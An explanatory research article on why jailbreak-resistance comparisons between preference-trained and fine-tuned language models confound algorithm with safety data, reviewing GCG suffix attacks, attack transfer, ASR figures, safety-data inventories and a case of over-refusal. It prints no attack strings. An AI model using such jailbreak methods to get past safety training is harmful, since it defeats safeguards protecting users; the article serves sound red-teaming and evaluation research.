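# Separating the effect of the training algorithm from the effect of safety data when comparing how well language models resist jailbreaks

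## Why a difference between two checkpoints does not show which part of training caused it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further in several stages. Part of this further training teaches it to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite that training. Some models are far easier to jailbreak than others, and researchers want to know which part of training causes the difference.

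When one checkpoint resists jailbreaks better than another, the cause could be the training algorithm (the procedure that adjusts the model) or the safety data (the material about how the model should treat harmful requests). Published comparisons often find that models trained on preferences resist jailbreaks better than models trained only on example answers. But the two groups usually differ in their safety data as well, so these comparisons don't show whether the algorithm or the data caused the difference.

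### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word over a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

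Next, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. This teaches it to answer questions and, if some of the examples are refusals, to refuse.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert writes that preference training adjusts the model at the level of whole responses, while SFT works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that, unlike SFT, it includes negative examples, so the model also learns what to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward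 model.

Many training recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a math problem.

A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at any point along this path. Some developers publish one for each stage. For *Tülu 3*, an open recipe that much later research builds on, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The order and number of stages vary between recipes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's recipe, which runs six reinforcement-learning stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and agent work between SFT and RLHF. DeepSeek trained R1 with a long run of reinforcement learning and then went back to SFT. A label such as "RLHF model" therefore identifies only one of several stages and doesn't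 describe the data used in any of them.

### What safety data looks like

At the SFT stage, safety data consists mostly of harmful requests paired with refusals. It also includes harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, so that the model learns to distinguish them from harmful ones. In the Tülu 3 recipe, about 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts come from three collections on safety and non-compliance. Some of these prompts state a harmful request directly, while others are adversarial prompts, which rewrite or extend a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply.

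At the preference stage, each harmful request comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, built such pairs by sampling three responses from the model to each harmful prompt. When these included both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal became the chosen response and the unsafe completion the rejected one. A developer who uses RLHF can train the reward model on pairs like these, and the safety data then affects the language model only through the reward model's scores.

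Reinforcement learning can also use a safety reward that isn't based on preference pairs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) used a judge model to grade each answer to a harmful request from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete harmful help), and rewarded low grades. It rewarded answers to harmless requests for being helpful. RLVR often includes no safety reward. In Tülu 3, for example, it covers mathematics and instruction-following tasks that a program can check.

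General instruction data can include safety examples, which someone counting only the files marked "safety" would miss. *How I Aligned Your Model* took its general instruction data from a public collection and removed every reply that opened with a refusal, along with all rows derived from a known safety dataset.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with a harmful response, as decided by a stated judge. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies responses as harmful or harmless, as the judge. A lower ASR means a model is more robust to the attacks tested, as measured by the judge used.

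Direct requests and adversarial prompts need separate scores. Meade and colleagues found several models that refused most direct requests but complied when the researchers appended an optimised string of tokens.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so careful evaluations also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" all the Python processes on a server, a routine system administration task. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 1,240 direct harmful requests, 3,212 adversarial prompts and 1,774 harmless prompts.

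### A common cause

Confounding is the mixing of one factor's effect with another's because the two vary together in the cases compared. The training algorithm and the safety data vary together because both depend on how much the developer invests in safety. A developer who invests heavily tends to run preference training, collect more safety data, and pay for red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find failures that the developer can then train against. Each of these may make the model harder to jailbreak. A developer with a small budget is more likely to stop after SFT on a public dataset that contains few refusals or none.

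Cost strengthens the link between algorithm and data, because the developers who could pay for RLHF were largely the ones who could pay for the data. RLHF takes more compute, data and time than SFT, and Lambert describes open groups that could not afford preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

Published comparisons of jailbreak resistance can mix the effects of several training differences. Meade and colleagues compared models with and without preference training, and noted that several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive human red-teaming. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of jailbreak robustness, fine-tuned two older models directly on a jailbreak benchmark to test whether exposure to the benchmark could explain why newer models do better on it. A large gap remained, which *SoK* (2026) attributes to a combination of better data curation, multi-stage alignment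 and red-teaming. The experiment is evidence against benchmark leakage as the main explanation, but it cannot show how much each of the other three factors contributed.

The cause of a difference can be unclear even when both models come from the same developer and base model. The fully open OLMo 3 family has an Instruct branch and a Think branch for long reasoning. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues found that the final Instruct checkpoint gave unsafe answers 3.9% of the time and the final Think checkpoint 7.6%. The branches differ in both training data and objectives, so the researchers decline to attribute the gap to reasoning training.

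People have also wrongly blamed the training method for over-refusal. When chat models refused innocent questions in 2023, the common complaint was "too much RLHF". Lambert calls this inaccurate. He attributes the balance between refusing and answering to the method combined with the developers' guidelines for curating the data, and partly to the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation).

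### A worked example

Y(algorithm, data) is the attack success rate (ASR) of a checkpoint trained with a given algorithm and given safety data. The base model, the rest of the training data, the attacks and the judge are the same for every checkpoint. Two algorithms and two data conditions give four checkpoints. The following ASRs are invented.

| | Without safety data | With safety data |
|---|---|---|
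| SFT | 60% | 22% |
| DPO | 55% | 18% |

Suppose a published comparison contains only SFT without safety data and DPO with it. The difference in attack success rate is Y(SFT, without) − Y(DPO, with) = 60 − 18 = 42 points. Because the two checkpoints differ in both algorithm and safety data, the 42-point reduction can't be attributed to DPO alone.

To divide the 42 points, change one factor at a time. Change the algorithm first and the ASR goes from 60 to 55, then add the safety data and it goes from 55 to 18:

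(60 − 55) + (55 − 18) = 5 for the algorithm + 37 for the data.

Or add the data first, which takes the ASR from 60 to 22, and then change the algorithm, which takes it from 22 to 18:

(60 − 22) + (22 − 18) = 38 for the data + 4 for the algorithm.

Both sums are correct. They differ because the effect of DPO is 5 points without safety data and 4 points with it. This 1-point difference is an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

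Demographers have used the same arithmetic for decades, for example to work out how much of the difference between two death rates comes from the ages of the two populations. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes Kitagawa's method, which reports the interaction as a third component. In the example, it gives 5 points for the algorithm, 38 for the data and −1 for the interaction. The Das Gupta method, which *Factors related to the change in Swiss inpatient costs by disease* applies to hospital spending, divides the interaction among the factors so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which they are changed. With two factors, it averages the results from the two orders, which gives 4.5 points for the algorithm and 37.5 for the data. This division is a reporting convention, and calculating it still requires all four numbers.

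In the example, the order hardly matters because the data accounts for nearly all of the difference either way. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* likewise reports only minor differences between orders in work on life expectancy. This may not hold for language models. The order would matter if SFT with safety data had an ASR of 55% instead of 22% and the other cells stayed the same. Safety examples would then do little until preference training made use of them. Changing the algorithm first would attribute 5 points to the algorithm and 37 to the data, and changing the data first would reverse those figures. Statisticians call this sensitivity to order path dependency. It is a known difficulty with nonlinear models, and *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method* discusses it. The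 two published checkpoints score 60% and 18% whether SFT with safety data scores 22% or 55%, so their scores alone can't show which value is correct.

Testing the same two checkpoints on ten thousand more attack prompts would measure the 42-point difference very precisely, but it would not show how much of that difference comes from the training algorithm and how much from the safety data. Adding more models would not help either if every preference-trained model in the sample has plenty of safety data and every SFT model has none.

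Confounding can also reverse a comparison. DPO has the lower ASR in both columns of the original table, but a comparison between SFT with safety data (22%) and DPO without it (55%) makes preference training appear to raise ASR by 33 points.

In real training, an algorithm's effect can depend on the data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two copies of a partly trained model on a final 500 million tokens, one on web text and the other on safety-related text, then put both through identical SFT and identical DPO. Their refusal rates on harmful requests diverged after DPO. The copy trained on safety text lost less, even though its rate was not uniformly higher after SFT. The effect of the same DPO step therefore depended on data from much earlier in training. Outside safety, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier findings that DPO is more sensitive to data quality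 than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in classic RLHF.

The formula assumes that everything else is held fixed, but released checkpoints usually differ in other ways too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave 150 small models the same SFT and DPO with the same safety data, and the models still differed in how often jailbreaks worked on them. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of examples in post-training for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide (12% to 70% for the pretraining data), but much of any gap between two released models may come from something other than the algorithm or the safety data.

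### Why a developer needs the answer

Suppose a developer has the SFT model without safety data from the original table, with an ASR of 60%, and reads that preference training lowers ASR by 42 points. The developer builds a preference pipeline and trains on general-purpose pairs, but the ASR only falls to 55%. Adding safety examples and keeping the old algorithm would have lowered it to 22%. If the altered table were correct, safety examples alone would have lowered it only to 55%, and the developer would have had to pay for both safety examples and preference training.

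*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO, on a smaller and a larger dataset. The larger dataset raised the share of high- or medium-quality refusals after SFT from 32% to 45%. Adding DPO lowered the rate of false refusals to 11% on both datasets, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. Whether more data or DPO was the better choice therefore depended on which fault the team wanted to fix. But the DPO stage also added rejected responses to the training data, so part of its benefit may come from those responses rather than the algorithm.

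*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports three attempts at DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were close to perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. The team then switched to SFT with safety data. The paper attributes the failures to the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset, saying that DPO can have no effect under those conditions. If that is right, the failures came from using DPO on that model with so little data, and DPO might have worked with more preference pairs.

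## Judging a published comparison: preference-trained against fine-tuned open models

The 2025 journal version of Meade and colleagues' study reports a large gap in jailbreak resistance between preference-trained and fine-tuned models. It also includes a few pairs of models that come close to a controlled test. An earlier version, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), reported the gap but did not include the best-controlled pair.

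### How the study measured resistance

The study covers 13 open models. Developers trained six of them for safety with RLHF or DPO, and these form the preference-trained group: Gemma (2B and 7B, meaning two and seven billion parameters), Llama-2-Chat (7B and 13B) and Starling-7B (alpha and beta). The other seven are Vicuna (7B and 13B), Guanaco (7B and 13B), Koala-7B, OpenChat-3.5-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned several models of their own.

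The main attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The researchers ran each search for up to 24 hours on 25 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They made three attacks per target model and tried each one on that model and on others, to see whether it transferred.

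Llama-Guard classified the responses, which the researchers cut off at 64 tokens. On a sample of 256 responses, its labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It labels a toxic response as harmful even if the response doesn't help with the request.

The study reports the change in attack success rate, written ΔASR:

ΔASR = ASR with the attack − ASR without it, or zero if the difference is negative.

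Subtracting the rate of harmful answers without an attack separates the effect of the attack from the model's willingness to answer direct requests. It also limits a weak model's ΔASR. Koala gave harmful answers to 32% of AdvBench requests with no attack, so its ΔASR on those requests can't exceed 68 points.

### How large the gap is

Attacks built on Vicuna and Guanaco models had almost no effect on any of the six preference-trained models. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred poorly to them. When attacked directly, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-beta still had a ΔASR of zero after 100 search steps, while the fine-tuned models in the same test had reached 40 points or more.

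The final results of the direct attacks are less clear. The table gives the figures Meade and colleagues report for the 12 models on which they built attacks, along with each model's average rate of harmful answers to direct requests on five benchmarks.

| Model | Group | Harmful answers to direct requests | ΔASR, attacks built on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Preference-trained | 0.0% | 4.0 |
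| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preference-trained | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Starling-beta | Preference-trained | 1.0% | 32.0 |
| Starling-alpha | Preference-trained | 2.9% | 40.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Preference-trained | 0.2% | 44.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Preference-trained | 1.6% | 50.7 |
| Koala-7B | Fine-tuned | 20.4% | 40.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | Fine-tuned | 2.8% | 41.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 2.2% | 53.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | Fine-tuned | 12.1% | 54.7 |
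| Guanaco-13B | Fine-tuned | 8.0% | 60.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuned | 12.0% | 65.3 |

The preference-trained models average 33.3 points and the fine-tuned models 52.4, a gap of 19.1 points. But the groups overlap, since both Gemma models score higher than Koala and Vicuna-13B. Much of the gap also comes from one developer's models. Without the two Llama-2-Chat models, the preference-trained average rises to 41.7 and the gap shrinks to 10.8 points. The paper compares its own fine-tuned models with two preference-trained ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-beta, which have two of the three lowest scores in the table.

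Using ΔASR has the opposite effect for Koala, making it look as resistant as Starling-alpha. Both models' ASR rises by 40.0 points under attack, but Starling-alpha refused every AdvBench request when there was no attack. Adding the starting rates back gives an ASR of about 72% for Koala and 40% for Starling-alpha. The gap between the groups is therefore real in this sample, and ΔASR understates it for some models.

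The score of 4.0 for Llama-2-13B-Chat is fragile because it comes entirely from three harmful responses, all to the same one of the three attacks. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that tested 33 models against 18 attack methods, reports ASRs under GCG of 31.8% for the 7B Llama-2-Chat model and 30.2% for the 13B one. The two studies used different requests, judges and versions of the search, but the *HarmBench* figures don't suggest that the 13B model is much harder to attack than the 7B one.

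### Why failed transfer is weak evidence of resistance

An attack built on one model may fail on another because the second model is robust, or because the two models are too different for the same string to work on both. OpenChat shows that a failed transfer can be misleading. Meade and colleagues found that OpenChat, which is not in the preference-trained group, often resisted attacks built on other models. But attacks built on OpenChat itself raised its ASR by 53.3 points, and attacks built on two close relatives, the Starling models, raised it by 38.7 and 58.7 points.

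The attacks in the main transfer test all came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both in the fine-tuned group. Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala are also all built on Meta's LLaMA models, so attacks may transfer among them partly because of that shared base. But a shared base can't be the whole explanation, because attacks didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat.

Researchers also disagree about how often attacks transfer between models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) describe adversarial suffixes as often transferable and look for statistical properties that predict when transfer succeeds. Attacks built directly on each model are better evidence than transferred attacks for comparing training methods.

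### What else differs between the groups

Llama-2-Chat had far more safety training than the label "RLHF" suggests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models, lists 27,540 human-written SFT examples and 1,418,091 preference comparisons, covering helpfulness and safety together. Annotators wrote the prompts for these comparisons, and Meta told them to focus on adversarial prompts for the safety part. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. In the rest, both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Meta trained a separate reward model for safety on its own data and Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons. It repeated the cycle of collecting data and retraining through five versions of the chat model.

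The preference-trained Llama models that Meade and colleagues tested also learned partly by imitating a larger model's responses, much as Vicuna and Koala did. Through the early RLHF versions, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which it generated several responses to a prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. Only the 70B model generated these responses, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models, including the 7B and 13B, on them. *Llama 2* describes the update as similar to SFT. Meta later added reinforcement learning with PPO.

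The Starling developers collected their data differently. Zhu, Frick and colleagues say in the model's documentation, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, that they started from OpenChat 3.5 and used Nectar, a dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4. Nectar contains 183,000 chat prompts and 3.8 million pairwise comparisons, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. According to Finxter's blog article *Starling-7B*, the responses came from seven models, including Claude 2 and Llama 2. If so, Starling's preference data included answers from models that already had safety training.

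The fine-tuned group had less of this. Meade and colleagues describe Vicuna and Koala as distilled from larger aligned models, so they learned to refuse by copying another model's refusals. The table lists the main differences between the groups.

| Factor | Preference-trained group | Fine-tuned group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2, Gemma, and OpenChat 3.5 (itself built on Mistral-7B) | LLaMA models for Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco; MPT; Mistral-7B for OpenChat |
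| Size | 2B to 13B | 7B to 13B |
| Safety prompts | Llama 2: adversarial prompts written by annotators. Starling: part of a large set of ranked chat prompts | Vicuna and Koala: whatever harmful requests occur in the conversations they copy |
| Red-teaming | Extensive for several models | None mentioned in the study |
| Source of responses | Llama 2: human writers and earlier versions of the model, including the 70B. Starling: several other models, ranked by GPT-4 | Vicuna and Koala: larger aligned models |
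| Safety instruction in the system prompt during the test | Llama 2 and Starling: yes. Gemma: no system prompt | OpenChat: yes. Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT: no |

Model size probably explains little, since the two groups cover largely the same range of sizes. *HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B, but large differences between families. It attributes those differences to "training data and algorithms" together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

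The models differed in the system prompts used to test them, as well as in their training. Llama-2-Chat, Starling and OpenChat were given a long instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna was told only to be helpful, detailed and polite. This could have widened the gap between Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. It can't explain the overall pattern, because direct attacks succeeded against OpenChat despite the safety instruction, and Gemma resisted transferred attacks without any system prompt.

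Safety prompts and red-teaming are harder to rule out as explanations. The group with the lower average ΔASR is also the one whose developers worked hardest on safety data. Llama 2 has the lowest scores and the most extensive documented safety effort of these models.

### The pair with the same base model and dataset

Meade and colleagues trained two copies of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used SFT for one copy and DPO for the other. No other pair of models in the study shares both a base model and a dataset.

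The DPO copy did better on direct requests. These are the shares of harmful answers that Meade and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| I-CoNa (hate speech) | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| I-Controversial | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Q-Harm | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 8.3% | 2.8% |

With the dataset held fixed, DPO made the model refuse more direct requests but didn't make it harder to jailbreak with GCG. The two copies had similar average ΔASRs, and the GCG search broke the DPO copy as quickly as it broke the fine-tuned models.

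The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or the training data too limited, for DPO to work properly. They also concede that factors such as data and scale may matter apart from preference training.

DPO cut harmful answers to direct requests by two-thirds, so it had some effect. It could still have been too weak to protect against optimised attacks, since resisting them may take more training than refusing plain requests. Gemma-2B did only slightly worse than Gemma-7B under direct attack (50.7 points against 44.0). This and the *HarmBench* result are evidence against model size being a major factor, though neither comparison includes a model as small as 1.3B.

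Another possible explanation is that HH-RLHF lacks the data a model needs to resist this kind of attack, whichever algorithm trains on it. Testing this would require training the same pair on a dataset with many more adversarial prompts. If the DPO model then resisted attacks and the SFT model didn't, the algorithm would matter, but only with suitable data.

The two copies also aren't perfectly matched, because only the DPO copy learned from the rejected responses. The experiment used a single small model, trained once per algorithm, so it can't rule out a benefit from DPO in larger models. It does show that preference training on safety-related data isn't enough to produce the resistance seen in Llama-2-Chat.

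### Models that refuse direct requests but fall to optimised attacks

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of the Llama-2-7B base model, each on different safety data. They trained the first, DistilLlama2, on single-turn user conversations with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, to test whether training on that model's answers would also transfer its robustness. The second, Saferpaca, was trained on general instructions mixed with safety examples. The main text describes these examples as "a few hundred safety demonstrations", following the original study of the dataset, but the appendix specifies the version with 2,000. The third, SelfAlign, was trained on responses that a base model had generated under a short list of written guidelines.

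DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign usually refused direct requests. Their average rates of harmful answers were 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% respectively. DistilLlama2 even did better than Starling-beta, whose rate was 1.0%. The researchers also used the same settings to train a model on LIMA, a small set of high-quality general examples, and it gave harmful answers 63.2% of the time. This model and the first three all used SFT, so the data rather than the algorithm accounts for most of the difference between them.

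Under GCG, however, DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign all reached a ΔASR of at least 40 points within 100 search steps. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse but "does little to improve a model's adversarial robustness".

DistilLlama2 is the most informative comparison because it shares a base model and size with Llama-2-7B-Chat and learned from that model's responses. If robustness came from the style or content of those responses, training on them should have made DistilLlama2 robust too. Its failure to resist jailbreaks fits the view that SFT teaches a model to imitate the surface form of refusals, while preference training changes the model in a way that holds up under attack.

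The result is also consistent with a difference in the training prompts. DistilLlama2 learned from ordinary user conversations, which would rarely include elaborate attempts to get around a refusal, while Llama-2-Chat trained on prompts that annotators wrote for that purpose. SFT on Llama-2-Chat's answers to those adversarial prompts might have transferred much more of its robustness, but the study includes no such model. Saferpaca has the same limitation, since 2,000 safety instructions can cover many harmful topics without covering many ways of disguising a request.

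This explanation is less likely because it requires training on one kind of attack to carry over to a very different kind. People wrote the adversarial prompts used to train Llama 2, while GCG produces nonsensical strings.

*HarmBench* comes closer to testing whether a model can become robust without preference training. It trained the Mistral-7B base model on harmful requests, which it kept attacking with GCG throughout. The training raised the probability of a fixed refusal, lowered the probability of compliance, and included ordinary SFT on chat data, but used no preference pairs. The resulting model had an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for the two Llama-2-Chat models.

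The *HarmBench* model was also more robust than Zephyr-7B against every attack tested. Zephyr-7B is built on the same base model, and Zhu and colleagues list it as trained with SFT and DPO. Zephyr had preference training but not the *HarmBench* model's exposure to attacks. As in the reversed comparison in the worked example above, the model without preference training was more robust.

Preference training is therefore not necessary for resistance to GCG. The experiment is weaker evidence about plain SFT, which lacks the negative signal that comes from pushing the model away from compliance. The developers also trained the model against the same attack they then tested. The benefit was smaller for attacks that work differently, and across all the attacks the model ranked behind both Llama-2-Chat models.

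### OpenChat and Starling

Starling-alpha was trained further from OpenChat 3.5, and the two share a base model, size and system prompt, so comparing them shows what the further training did. In Meade and colleagues' figures, the average ΔASR under direct attack fell from 53.3 to 40.0 points, a difference of 10 of the 75 responses behind each average. Harmful answers to direct requests rose from 2.2% to 2.9%.

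Attack strings built on OpenChat worked just as well on its successor, Starling-alpha, where they scored 54.7 points. Starling's preference training left it vulnerable to these attacks.

Starling-beta looks much stronger. The same OpenChat attacks scored zero on it, as did attacks built on Starling-alpha. But its developers started from a later release of OpenChat and used a new 34B reward model, also trained on Nectar, according to *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, a description of the model by the hosting company Featherless AI. Its advantage over the OpenChat model in the study could come from the newer starting point, the reward model or other training changes. Both Starling models are in the preference-trained group and used the same preference dataset, yet OpenChat's attacks had opposite results on them.

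Zhu and colleagues list OpenChat's training as C-RLFT, a form of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, not SFT. The comparison with Starling-alpha is therefore between two reinforcement-learning methods, one of which came with Nectar, a large new set of ranked responses. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the data would require another model, OpenChat fine-tuned with SFT on Nectar's top-ranked responses.

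### Questions to ask about a published comparison

- Do any two of the models share a base model and safety data but differ in algorithm? If so, what does that pair show when considered separately from the group averages?
- Did the SFT models train on adversarial prompts, or only on direct requests?
- Who or what wrote the training responses, and did any of the models copy one that already had safety training?
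- Which training steps does each label cover? Some "RLHF" models learned partly by SFT on selected responses, and some "fine-tuned" models used reinforcement learning.
- Did people red-team the models in one group and then train on the failures?
- Did every model receive the same system prompt during the test?
- Did the researchers build attacks on each model, or only transfer them from others?
- Do the groups overlap, and how much of the gap remains without the most robust model family?
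- Does the study report the ASR without an attack as well as the change that the attack causes?

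## Counting the safety data and deciding what to match

To compare two training algorithms fairly, a researcher has to give both the same safety data. This requires counting the safety data used to train each model. Dataset labels alone don't provide that count. The researcher also has to decide what "the same" means when the algorithms learn from different kinds of material.

### An inventory, stage by stage

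Safety behaviour can come from any stage of training, so the inventory has to cover all of them.

1. For pretraining, note whether the developer filtered out harmful text or added text about safety or AI.
2. For SFT, count the refusals, keeping direct requests and adversarial prompts apart.
3. Count the harmless requests that look harmful and come with helpful answers.
4. For preference training, count the pairs with harmful prompts and sort them by what the chosen and rejected responses do.
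5. Find out who or what judged the responses, and copy out the criteria. If there is a reward model, do the same for its training data.
6. For any later reinforcement learning, list the prompts and what earns a reward.
7. Search the general data at every stage for refusals and harmful requests.

Lambert and colleagues published enough about Tülu 3 to fill in most of the list.

| Stage | Safety data in Tülu 3 |
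|---|---|
| Pretraining | Outside the recipe, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models |
| SFT | 110,983 of 939,344 prompts (11.8%) |
| DPO | 63,695 of the 425,145 prompts listed (15.0%), though no single model's final mix uses them all |
| Preference judge | GPT-4o, with no criterion for harmlessness |
| RLVR | No safety source among the 29,946 prompts |

Pretraining is already matched if both checkpoints share a base model. If they don't, pretraining text can change the effect of later training, as in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Text without harmful requests can matter too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in the pretraining data can itself make a model more or less aligned.

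At the SFT stage, the size of a safety dataset is a poor guide to the number of refusals in it. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) released WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 synthetic examples and one of the three safety collections in Tülu 3. It has four parts:

| | Harmful requests, refused | Harmless look-alikes, answered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Adversarial | 82,728 | 78,706 |

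Almost half of these examples teach the model to help. The 132,778 harmful rows contain at most 50,050 different refusals, because the researchers made the adversarial prompts by rewriting the direct ones and reused the refusals they already had.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* counted the distinct tricks in adversarial prompts and found an average of 1.8 per prompt in a sample from HH-RLHF, compared with 5.5 and 6.9 in jailbreak attempts from two large collections of chatbot logs. Meade and colleagues trained their matched SFT and DPO models on HH-RLHF, so neither is likely to have seen many elaborate jailbreaks.

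Harmless look-alikes need to resemble the harmful requests in form as well as in topic. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that almost all the short task requests in its safety data (those starting with "Write" or "Explain", for example) were paired with refusals, which could have taught a model to refuse short requests. The researchers had another model rewrite short prompts from a safety dataset into harmless requests of the same form, and added these to the data.

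A refusal dataset may also cover more than safety. The 10,983 CoCoNot prompts in Tülu 3 include requests that are incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond what a model can do, as well as unsafe ones. A source's share of the data can differ between training stages. In the version of the OLMo 3 data that *Alignment Pretraining* used, CoCoNot supplied about 0.5% of the SFT examples and 1.5% of the preference pairs.

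Preference pairs with a harmful prompt come in four kinds: a refusal preferred over a harmful answer, one refusal preferred over another, one harmful answer preferred over another, and a harmful answer preferred over a refusal. The last kind trains the model to comply, so counting it among the "safety pairs" would be a mistake. Source names rarely help with this count. None of the eight sources in the final Tülu 3 preference mixes has "safety" in its name, because the safety prompts are listed under headings such as "SFT Reused". Chang and colleagues report that the OLMo 2 1B mix also has no source labeled as safety, though some of its pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT.

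### When the judge has no criterion for harmlessness

To build preference pairs for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means.

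None of the four criteria measures whether a response is harmful, and some penalize refusals. The instruction-following guideline gives the lowest score to a response that doesn't address the task. The honesty guideline gives a 3 to a response that declines. A refusal and a fluent harmful answer to the same harmful request might score as follows. The numbers are invented, except the 3 for honesty.

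| Criterion | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 5 |
| Instruction-following | 1 | 5 |
| Honesty | 3 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 5 |

A judge that applied the guidelines literally would choose the harmful answer. GPT-4o has had safety training and may rate harmful answers lower anyway, so the only way to know how often it chose them is to inspect the finished pairs. Tülu 3's safety scores fell during DPO, which is consistent with a rubric that undervalues refusals but doesn't prove that the rubric caused the drop.

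Replacing the judge made little difference to safety scores. Lambert and colleagues trained DPO models on ratings from five different judges, using the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the models' average scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, so the test provides little evidence about how the judges rate responses to harmful requests.

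Some preference data is built without a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes delta learning, which takes the chosen response from a strong model (Qwen3 32B for OLMo 3) and the rejected one from a weak model (Qwen3 0.6B). On a harmful prompt, the safety signal depends on how these two models respond. If both refuse, the trained model learns a style of refusal. If only the weak one refuses, the trained model learns to comply.

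Preference pairs on unrelated topics may also affect jailbreak resistance. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled during DPO, and that the delta-learning pairs raised it more than the pairs judged by GPT. The study concerns agreement, not refusal, but it shows that counting only the pairs about a behaviour can miss other data that changes it.

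### Where safety data hides

Chatbot logs are the best-known source of hidden refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) report in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that Vicuna copied refusals from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new responses for prompts that had no response or had one from a weaker model, so the data could include GPT-4o's refusals to any of those prompts.

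General instruction mixes also contain refusals. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found them in Tulu2Mix, the data for Tülu 3's predecessor, including self-contradictory responses that began with a refusal and ended with compliance. Removing every response that matched a list of refusal keywords made the resulting model much less safe than one trained on the original mix. Using the original mix as a "no safety data" condition would therefore underestimate the effect of adding safety data.

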